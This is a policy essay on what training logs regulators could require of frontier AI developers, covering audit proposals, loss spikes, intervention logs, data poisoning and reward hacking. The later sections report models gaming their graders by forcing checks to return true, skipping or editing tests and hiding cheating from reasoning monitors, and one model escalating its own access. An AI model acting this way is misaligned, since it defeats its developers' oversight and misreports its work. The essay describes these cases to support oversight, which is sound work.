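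In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outsiders much deeper access to the company. Auditors would see model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and would interview staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it has to provide. They argue against relying on public summaries partly because many important details are legitimately secret and partly because interpreting them takes expertise. They also point out that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they want automated monitoring and new reviews after major events. These proposals all assume that the developer has kept the relevant records.

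The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would deal with that problem. For pretraining, the minimum includes the source and licence of each part of the data, the filtering steps, enough of the training configuration to reproduce the run, and the evaluations used to justify release. For later training on human feedback, the trail would link each reward model and preference dataset to the runs that used it. The trail is very good for tracing a model's lineage but weaker on what happened within a run, since the minimum list for pretraining leaves out loss curves and restarts. The list also ties lineage to released checkpoints, although an abandoned run should still leave a record of its approval to start.

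Two legislative proposals would give officials or their appointees more direct access. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy demand a frontier model's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training. None of the other proposals covers such a broad range of raw material but, like the European Commission's powers, the Act would reach only records that still exist.

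California's ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would instead put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's AI rules to model development. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state could also issue emergency orders requiring them to disclose information about an incident. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026), in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, complains that it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met the reporting threshold in California's existing law, and that much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from voluntary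 reports. OpenAI, for instance, published six such reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The office's summary does not name any training records that developers would have to keep for the evaluators.

The proposals look quite different when applied to the September breach:

| Proposal | Form of record | What it would probably have given an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Summary before training | The plan for monitoring the model, but no sign that part of it had failed |
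| ARI's filings | Summary, with internal records open to examination | Little, unless the breach changed how far OpenAI had automated its research |
| Brundage and colleagues | Raw records, for auditors | Any logs OpenAI had kept, once an auditor asked |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Raw event records | The model version, the configuration and who approved the run |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Raw records, for the Department of Energy | Details of the training on request |
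| ASSURE Act | Incident report, plus evaluators on site | A report within 24 hours |

Summaries are quick to read and reveal fewer secrets, but the developer decides how to write them. Raw records let an outsider redo the analysis, but require much more storage, staff and security. ARI's compromise, in which the developer files summaries and keeps the records behind them, seems the best starting point for most training telemetry. However, because the regulator opens the records when a filing looks suspicious, a skilfully misleading filing would escape inspection. The regulator would therefore also have to inspect some records without prior suspicion.

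### A five-part test

Even when the purpose of a logging duty is clear, there are many things a developer could log. The proposals contain most of the criteria for choosing among them, and the rest come from the debate over compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a trigger for regulating AI models because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it and measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also warn that compute is only a rough proxy for risk and should not determine on its own what precautions a developer takes.

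Relevance to risk and outside verification matter just as much for a logging duty. Early measurement matters mainly for warnings, so it need not apply to every record. Belfield's reply about burden suggests a preference for information that companies already hold. The Seoul commitments excuse companies from publishing commercial secrets where the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. ARI defines its categories by broad function so that they will still apply if the way developers build AI changes. Combining these gives a five-part test for whether it is reasonable to require a signal:

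1. It says something about risk.
2. It costs little beyond what the developer already collects.
3. An outsider can check it.
4. It reveals little to competitors.
5. It survives changes in training method.

The time between a serious alert and the model stopping does well on all five criteria. It shows whether a safeguard works, and alerting systems almost certainly record it already. An auditor can compare the developer's figure with the cluster's own job records, or trigger a test alert and time the response. A rival would learn almost nothing useful from the figure. It would also make sense for any training method, as long as someone is monitoring the model.

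Other signals fall short for different reasons. The KL penalty fails on durability, since Olmo 3's developers had already dropped it. An estimate of how many hours of human research an AI replaced is relevant to risk, but outsiders can hardly check it. A full description of the training data may reveal a lot about a model's dangers, for example if the data includes biological sequences, but it is also among the things companies most want to hide from competitors.

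How much a signal reveals is partly a matter of judgement, and companies' views can change. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of about 4. A developer that publishes this trend would find it hard to argue that a regulator should never see a loss figure, though a detailed curve for each run could still reveal more.

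The test should weigh a record's purpose against cost and secrecy rather than work as a simple pass mark. Samples of what a model wrote during reinforcement learning are expensive to store and may expose valuable training methods, but investigators could not reconstruct the September breach without them. That purpose justifies some expense, and the developer can hold the samples securely unless an investigator needs them. A signal that provides no information about risk isn't worth requiring even if it is free.

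### Would mandatory metrics freeze a young science?

The most serious objection to requiring particular measurements is that nobody yet knows which ones are best. Once a law requires a metric, developers must keep producing it even after researchers find a better one, and they may shape their training to make the number look good. Smaller developers might also copy the legal list without considering what their own models need.

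OpenAI's experience supports this. If a law had copied the company's monitoring practice in June 2026, it would have left out some training runs in which models used tools. By mid-August OpenAI had changed the practice, and by October it had also changed how it connected training to the internet. OpenAI says its guidelines for safety cases are early and that it expects to revise them.

Industry groups raise similar worries about AI regulation more generally. In September 2026 the Business Software Alliance opposed two new California laws on AI auditing because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. A law's definition of the companies it covers can also go out of date, which is the theme of the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should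 Too* (2026). ARI concedes that its own compute threshold could become outdated, since better algorithms may let future models match today's best with less compute. It proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle.

ARI would address the wider problem by putting only broad categories in the statute and leaving the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines to rulemaking. For instance, a statute could require records of "reward and independent evaluation", and the regulator could decide each year what that means for current training methods. ARI would also end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

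Broad logging categories are a good answer to the worry about outdated metrics, but they make it easier for a developer to comply with a paragraph of prose, as the AI Act's "other relevant details related to the training" shows. To prevent this, the regulator would have to issue the detailed rules promptly and employ people who understand training well enough to revise them.

What the rules require developers to do also matters. A duty to calculate a particular metric can hold back research if the metric turns out to be poor. A duty to keep, in their original form, the measurements a developer already uses to run its training interferes much less, because the records change when the methods do. But a developer could stop measuring something awkward, so the regulator would probably still need a short list of compulsory measurements, and these should have to do well on all five parts of the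 test.

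## Loss, gradient and restart records

A developer almost certainly already has its loss curve, gradient norm and list of restarts, so they are natural first candidates for the five-part test, though they differ a lot in value. A loss spike usually reflects a temporary numerical problem in training and has little to do with whether the model is dangerous. The record of how engineers responded to the spike is more useful to an outsider.

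### What causes a loss spike

Bad data is the obvious explanation for a spike, and it is sometimes correct. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in the training of JetBrains' Mellum2 to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated across the model's entire context.

Whether text sets off a loss spike depends partly on the state of the model and the training program, so text that triggers a spike at one point in training is often harmless at another. The loss of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in 2022, spiked roughly 20 times even though the engineers capped the gradient norm, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). *COPUS* (2026) reports that the engineers recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the data that triggered it. When they trained on the same batches from a different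 checkpoint, the loss did not spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) found that in small models, skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike.

Part of that state belongs to the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. In a typical setup, v keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. If a weight's gradient stays near zero for 1,000 steps, v shrinks to about 37% of its earlier value (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and √v to about 61%. The next gradient of normal size moves the weight about 65% further than it would have before. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this kind of decay before each of seven spikes in a 10-million-parameter model, though noise from random batch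 selection made the exact timing of spikes hard to predict.

Rounding errors are another cause. To save time and memory, developers do much of the arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Suppose a model's raw scores for two possible next tokens are 3.0 and 3.9. The second token should be about 2.5 times as likely (e^0.9), and bfloat16 can represent the difference well enough. If both scores drift up by 297, the probabilities should stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But bfloat16 can represent only even numbers around 300, so it rounds both 300.0 and 300.9 to 300, and the two tokens become equally likely.

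Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of error explains what they call time-bomb spikes. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical loss curves for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. In even smaller models, lowering the precision of the final layer made the failure happen earlier, while 32-bit arithmetic prevented it. The researchers chose high learning rates to provoke the problem, so it may be rarer in well-tuned large runs.

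Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links its loss spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing seemed to make those values worse.

In the published accounts, faulty hardware causes restarts far more often than it causes spikes. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months, while Meta was training OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. An ordinary failure just stops the job, though a chip that returned wrong numbers without crashing could presumably cause a spike.

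### How engineers respond

The simplest response to a loss spike is to do nothing. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Ling's training program skips the update when it detects a spike and mixes the same data back in later.

Engineers usually respond to a wide loss spike by rolling back to a checkpoint, but sometimes the spike comes back. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Near step 199,555 of its first phase, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The training program restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. A rollback to step 196,000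 got past that point, but new spikes followed. The program then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before an earlier restart point worked.

Engineers can also lower the learning rate, as Meta's did several times on OPT-175B. For MIST, a set of models trained on molecules, a much lower rate prevented spikes but slowed training and left the final loss higher, according to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025). Meta's engineers also tightened the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, tried a different optimizer and abandoned it, and installed a newer version of their training software. Each of these changes affected the final model, but a loss curve would show only that something had happened, not what the engineers had changed.

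### A workable definition

A rule that mentions loss spikes has to define them. *K2-Horizon* uses a definition from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same institute. At each step, the engineers compare the loss with its median over a trailing window and divide the difference by the typical fluctuation:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between recent losses and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. The window covers 1% of the run.

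Here is a simplified example with a window of only nine steps. Suppose the last nine losses were 2.01, 1.99, 2.00, 2.02, 1.98, 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00. Their median is 2.00 and their MAD is 0.01, so the next loss counts as a spike if it is above about 2.074. The series then continues like this:

| Step | Loss | z | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 4.0 | High, but below the threshold |
| 11 | 2.30 | 20.2 | Episode starts |
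| 12 | 2.12 | 8.1 | Episode continues |
| 13 | 2.02 | 0.3 | First step below 2 |
| 14 | 2.01 | 0.0 | Second step below 2 |
| 15 | 2.00 | −0.7 | Third step below 2; episode ends |

Medians work better here than averages because one extreme value barely moves them. But if the loss goes up and stays up, the median eventually rises to match it. If the loss had remained at 2.30 from step 11 on, the median would have reached 2.30 after five steps, and the test would have stopped flagging anything. *EnergyCal* (2026) therefore reports the highest training loss and the final validation loss as well as its spike count.

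Developers also use different definitions for different jobs. The alarm on K2-Horizon's largest model triggered a rollback when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and went above 1.2 at least once. These fixed limits suit one model on one mixture of data, so they would be useless in a regulation.

### Stable and unstable runs since PaLM

Several large models have since trained with few spikes or none. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable spikes and no rollbacks for DeepSeek-V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This does not rule out spikes that went away by themselves.

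*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) makes a stronger claim, reporting no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. The model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is unrelated to K2-Horizon. The paper publishes the unsmoothed loss for every step except those at the very beginning. It credits the lack of spikes to QK-Clip, which scales down the relevant weights whenever an attention score exceeds 100, the limit the team chose. Attention scores determine how much each token draws on the others. In a smaller test model, they had exceeded 1,000, a level that often leads to spikes.

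*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also reports no spikes in three models, the largest of which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in a 17.6-trillion-token pretraining run. Its engineers had earlier seen sharp spikes that training could not recover from, and stopped them by changing the 16-bit format for one part of the optimizer.

Loss spikes are still a problem. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges" in training DeepSeek's next generation of models, and rollbacks did not stop the spikes from recurring. DeepSeek's engineers found two fixes that worked, one that changes how the router is updated and another that limits extreme values, but say they do not fully understand why. K2-Horizon's largest model needed 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps each, and 35 of them followed a spike. The longest discarded 4,217 steps,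 or about 141 billion tokens of training, which is more than Olmo 3's main mid-training stage used.

Claims of stability are also hard to compare, because a developer can count spikes over the whole history of a run or only on the surviving path, the part that led to the final model. In the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest run, 83 spike episodes were on the surviving path and 184 were on branches that the engineers later discarded. A loss curve from the surviving path alone would leave out 69% of the episodes. A rule requiring developers to keep the loss curve should therefore explicitly cover abandoned branches.

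### Do spikes matter for safety?

A loss spike is weak evidence about safety, because harmless spikes are common and serious changes can happen without one. When K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model was 20,000 steps into mid-training, its score dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on the GSM8K maths test. The loss showed no corresponding spike, and both scores recovered by the next checkpoint tested. Similarly, the loss was still falling when SmolLM3's engineers found their bug at 1 trillion tokens.

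The loss can also stay nearly steady when something is going wrong inside the model. In Step 3.5 Flash, the outputs of one or two experts in some of the deeper layers grew explosively while the loss barely changed. The engineers noticed because they were comparing the largest output in each layer with the median. That comparison would make a poor legal requirement because it doesn't apply to models without experts.

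The gradient norm adds only a little information. Marin's engineers noticed high values just before spikes. *K2-Horizon* found that each standard-deviation increase in the log gradient norm during the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike starting. Higher values 11 to 100 steps beforehand made no measurable difference. The late rise may be the beginning of the spike itself, so even an engineer watching the run live could do little with it.

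#### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is a more serious test of what loss records can reveal. An attacker plants documents on the public web, hoping that a developer will train on them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents such an attack needs. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a string of random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

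A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues measured whether the attack worked, not whether the loss curve would have exposed it. A rough calculation suggests it would not. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and K2-Horizon's largest model used batches of 33.6 million tokens. If one poisoned document landed in a batch of that size and each of its tokens had a loss 10 higher than ordinary text, the batch's average loss would rise by about 0.0005. That model's loss normally fluctuated by about 0.012, more than 20 times as much. Smaller batches would dilute the document less,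 but an attacker has no reason to put many poisoned documents in the same batch.

A developer that logged the loss of each document separately might well catch this attack, because random tokens are extremely hard to predict. It would be less likely to catch a backdoor written in fluent prose. The same researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Such examples need not have unusual loss, which measures only how predictable the text is. Once investigators know the trigger phrase, searching the stored training data for it would be far more effective than studying the loss.

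### The records against the five-part test

The loss curve is weakest on relevance to risk but does better on the rest of the test. Keeping it takes almost no resources, although finer measurements can take many to collect. Step 3.5 Flash's engineers found that a job on 4,096 GPUs generated nearly 6 million monitoring messages at each step, and that collecting them in the obvious way would have roughly doubled the training time. They built a separate server to collect the messages, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second per step. Recording one loss value per step doesn't require such a server.

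An outsider with a checkpoint, the saved optimizer state and the original data order could rerun a short stretch of training and compare the results with the log. The match would be approximate. When K2-Horizon's engineers tried the same steps six times, one attempt had no loss spike. Competitors might learn something from a detailed loss curve, so the regulator should not need to publish it. Loss will probably remain useful to log as long as developers pretrain by predicting text, even if other methods change, though it is less informative in reinforcement learning.

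Restart records are more relevant to risk because they show which saved version of a model the developer continued training. After OpenAI's September breach, for example, an investigator would want to know whether training resumed from a checkpoint saved before or after the model reached the internet. If it was saved after, the weights could still contain anything the model learned from the episode. Restarts also happen under any training method, and a list of them would be of little use to a rival.

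### Reporting every spike or keeping an intervention log

If a regulator required developers to report every spike, officials would soon stop reading the reports. Under K2-Horizon's definition, its six models would have generated 1,316 reports from pretraining alone, counting the discarded branches. The 7-billion-parameter model would have accounted for 509 of them, more than the 375-billion-parameter model, while the much larger Kimi K2 would have generated none. Half of the first-phase episodes on the 375-billion-parameter model's surviving path lasted four steps or fewer. The requirement would also give developers a reason to choose a lenient threshold, or to accept a worse model in exchange for a smoother curve.

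It makes more sense to require developers to keep the full curve, along with the gradient norm, and an intervention log. *K2-Horizon* already draws a useful line between automatic restarts, which its engineers treat as routine, and interventions, which are deliberate changes by people to the configuration, data or code. Software can record the routine restarts. For each rollback or configuration change, the log should give:

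- the time and the last step reached
- the checkpoint from which training resumed
- the cause, as the engineers understood it then
- any data skipped or settings changed
- the person who made or approved the decision

Developers have to be allowed to record a cause as "unknown", since DeepSeek's engineers could not fully explain even the fixes that worked. If a developer finds the cause later, it can add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

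A manual log will miss changes that people don't know they have made, as when Marin's engineers switched off their filter by accident. The training software should therefore compare the settings at every restart with the previous ones and log any difference automatically. It should also automatically log changes made during the run.

Detailed logs of this kind are practical, though few developers publish them. Meta released the logbook for OPT-175B in 2022, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, describes the release of complete logbooks as rare. A confidential log should be easier for developers to accept than a public one. Engineers may still write vaguely if they expect entries to be used against them personally, so the log could identify people by role while the developer keeps the list of names in case of an investigation.

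## Gaps between training reward and independent evaluation

Reward logs bear more directly on safety than loss curves do, because reinforcement learning shapes what a model does as well as what it can predict. But a reward only approximates what the developer wants. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well without doing what its developer intended, and a reward log would record this as a success. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) gives an example from one of OpenAI's own training runs. The model had to fix a small code repository so that its tests passed. It noted in its reasoning that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could get around the tests by making a verification function always return "true".

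Detecting reward hacking requires comparing the training reward with a separate measure of what the developer wanted. The difference between the two is the reward-evaluation gap. A gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted.

### Why a rising reward can hide a worsening model

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on this gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Measuring how far those scores drift from people's preferences would take a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers,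 then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They tried two ways of optimizing: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so the weights never change. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. These formulas fitted the gold score R well:

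Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model scores zero. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly exploitation of the proxy reduces those gains. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were harder to exploit.

Take a reinforcement learning run with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The gold score peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero. That gives d = e^(α/β − 1) = e, or about 2.72, which is a KL divergence of about 7.4. Suppose also that the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d. (In the experiment, it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.) The run then looks like this:

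| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.00 | −0.32 |

An engineer who logged only the proxy score would see steady progress throughout, but by the last row the model's score from the gold model is lower than it was before training.

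Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization pushes the model towards outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may learn to favour length and keep rewarding longer answers well past the point where length helps. Retraining the proxy on fresh judgements should reduce the problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into k stages, each with a newly trained proxy, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. In the example, two stages would raise the gold score at d = 4 from 1.23 to about 2.61. An auditor reading a reward curve would therefore want to know when the developer replaced its reward model.

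Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its experiments, GPT-4 judged the answers in place of a gold model.

A regulator could not turn the formula into a workable limit on KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. The peak also moves with the quality of the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that it must depend on how many human comparisons the developer used to build the proxy, and that in practice nobody observes the gold reward. The 2022 models were also too weak to manipulate their grader deliberately,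 and the researchers cautioned that their trends might not hold once models could.

### Hacking in frontier training runs

Models have since become much better at finding flaws in their graders. Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier OpenAI model while it trained on coding tasks. Each task ran in an environment, which included the problem, the tools the model could use, and the program that graded its work. The model found two tricks that worked in almost every environment. One ended the program early, before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip tests. Reinforcement learning rewarded both, and their use spread to nearly every environment.

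The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to check each episode (one attempt at a task) for cheating. When it read the trained model's chain of thought, it caught 95% of the episodes that used either trick. When it saw only the actions and final output, it caught 60% of them, and 40% of those that used the early exit. The monitor flagged the test-skipping trick before any researcher noticed it. Engineers then fixed the environments, and the cheating rate dropped sharply.

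The researchers could calculate these percentages only because both hacks left a string in the code that a simple text search could find afterwards. They had no such check for hacks that nobody had identified. The monitor also flagged rarer hacks suited to particular problems, such as decompiling a leftover file that contained the reference solution.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that linked reward hacking in production-like training to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour goes on to misbehave in other, possibly more dangerous ways. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, is fairly reassuring about this risk. The company had created misaligned models on purpose, but small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The report also says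 that the study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the finding may not carry over.

According to the same report, Anthropic checked its environments for exploitable rewards before training and fixed many problems, but missed some. It also monitored the episodes during training. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. Some of the hacks it missed would be hard for a person to spot too. In one, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In others, the model completed only the part of the task that would be graded.

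Mythos Preview is also the best argument for keeping this kind of record. Early internal users found that the model sometimes escalated its own access or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not understood the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Anthropic's training monitors had already picked up "loosely-analogous forms of reward hacking", but it was unclear how these would carry over to real use. An outside reviewer might not have predicted the behaviour either, but after the problems appeared, a reviewer with a dated record of the flagged episodes could check what the company knew and when.

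### Cheating rates in tests and system cards

Published cheating rates are hard to interpret because small changes to a test can shift them greatly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, a function that should return 2 for certain inputs would pass only if it returned 3. They told the models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

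When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved a realistic code repository and 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, or built an object that compared as equal to anything.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. On the repository tasks with contradictory tests, letting it hand the problem to a human cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Because the cheating rate depends so heavily on the instructions, a log that omits them is close to useless.

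System cards have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is probably good news, but the card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. If the flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour being harder to see. This effect may be small in ordinary use, because OpenAI bases its concern about evasion largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

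Cheating can also undermine the independent evaluations meant to detect it. In June 2026, the testing organization METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the longest tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, counting them as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to over 270 hours. Excluding them left so little data that the estimate was too uncertain to use. METR considered none of the figures robust.

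### When the grader sees the reasoning

Monitors catch far more hacking when they can read a model's reasoning, but penalizing the model when its reasoning looks bad can teach it to hide its cheating. When Baker and colleagues applied this penalty to a smaller, non-frontier model, it cheated less than before and solved more problems honestly. It still cheated at a significant rate, however, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero because the model had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning before editing the tests.

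For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep the chain of thought hidden from the programs that assign rewards. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Both companies have since disclosed that they accidentally trained on the chain of thought.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed the reasoning of the final Mythos Preview model.

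Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other exposures at the company. In one, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The earlier exposure, in Opus 4, seems to have resulted from confusion within the company about whether avoiding exposure was a priority.

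OpenAI followed in May 2026 with *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company had built an automated system to detect this kind of exposure, and it scanned past training runs. It found exposure in several already-released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Its tests found no clear loss of monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour.

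Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but explains what the evidence could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down, only about one episode in 67,000 would be affected. OpenAI's tests could easily miss this, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer thought it unlikely, perhaps a 3% chance, that the training had suppressed such evidence.

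The importance of a small exposure depends on the total amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI left that figure out of its post because it is commercially sensitive. A regulator or auditor could receive the figure in confidence.

Redwood also suggests two checks that take little effort. The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If the grader saw the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. At 1.5% the chance is about 78%, and at 0.01% about 1%. The second check, which can catch rare errors, is to take many stored episodes, change only the chain of thought and run the grader again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning. Redwood estimates that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would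 take a couple of person-weeks.

### What a developer could log

Five kinds of record would cover most of what an outsider needs to know about reward hacking:

- the average reward in each environment at regular steps, with the number of episodes and the version of the instructions
- scores on the same tasks from a separate check that does not affect the reward
- the share of sampled episodes that a monitor flagged as exploits, with the monitor's version and the share that people confirmed
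- every change to a grader or environment, with its date and the reason
- whether any grader could read the chain of thought, in which environments, and how the developer tested this

Developers have to log reward separately for each environment because an overall average can hide a hack. In a run with 200 equally common environments, if the model discovers a trick that lifts its reward in one of them from 0.30 to 1.00 overnight, the overall average rises by just 0.0035. The curve for that environment would show an obvious jump. The jump can also come from genuine learning, so it doesn't prove cheating, but it is a reason to read some episodes.

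For coding tasks, the separate check could be a second set of tests that the model never sees. If the model passes 90% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. The hidden tests should also vary the conditions of the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing model earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, so a hidden test with the coin in its usual place would have shown no gap.

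The separate check also loses its value if developers keep adjusting training until the model passes it. Anthropic tries to avoid this by using different measurements to find problems and to judge fixes. When its monitors or audits reveal a problem, engineers build a new test that recreates the problem and judge their fixes against that test. They do not train the model against the original monitors.

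The share of episodes that a monitor flags may be well below the true rate of cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the repository tasks. A monitor may also miss the same hacks repeatedly. Baker and colleagues worry that if engineers fix only the flaws a monitor finds, they could gradually push the model towards hacks the monitor cannot detect, though they had found no evidence of this.

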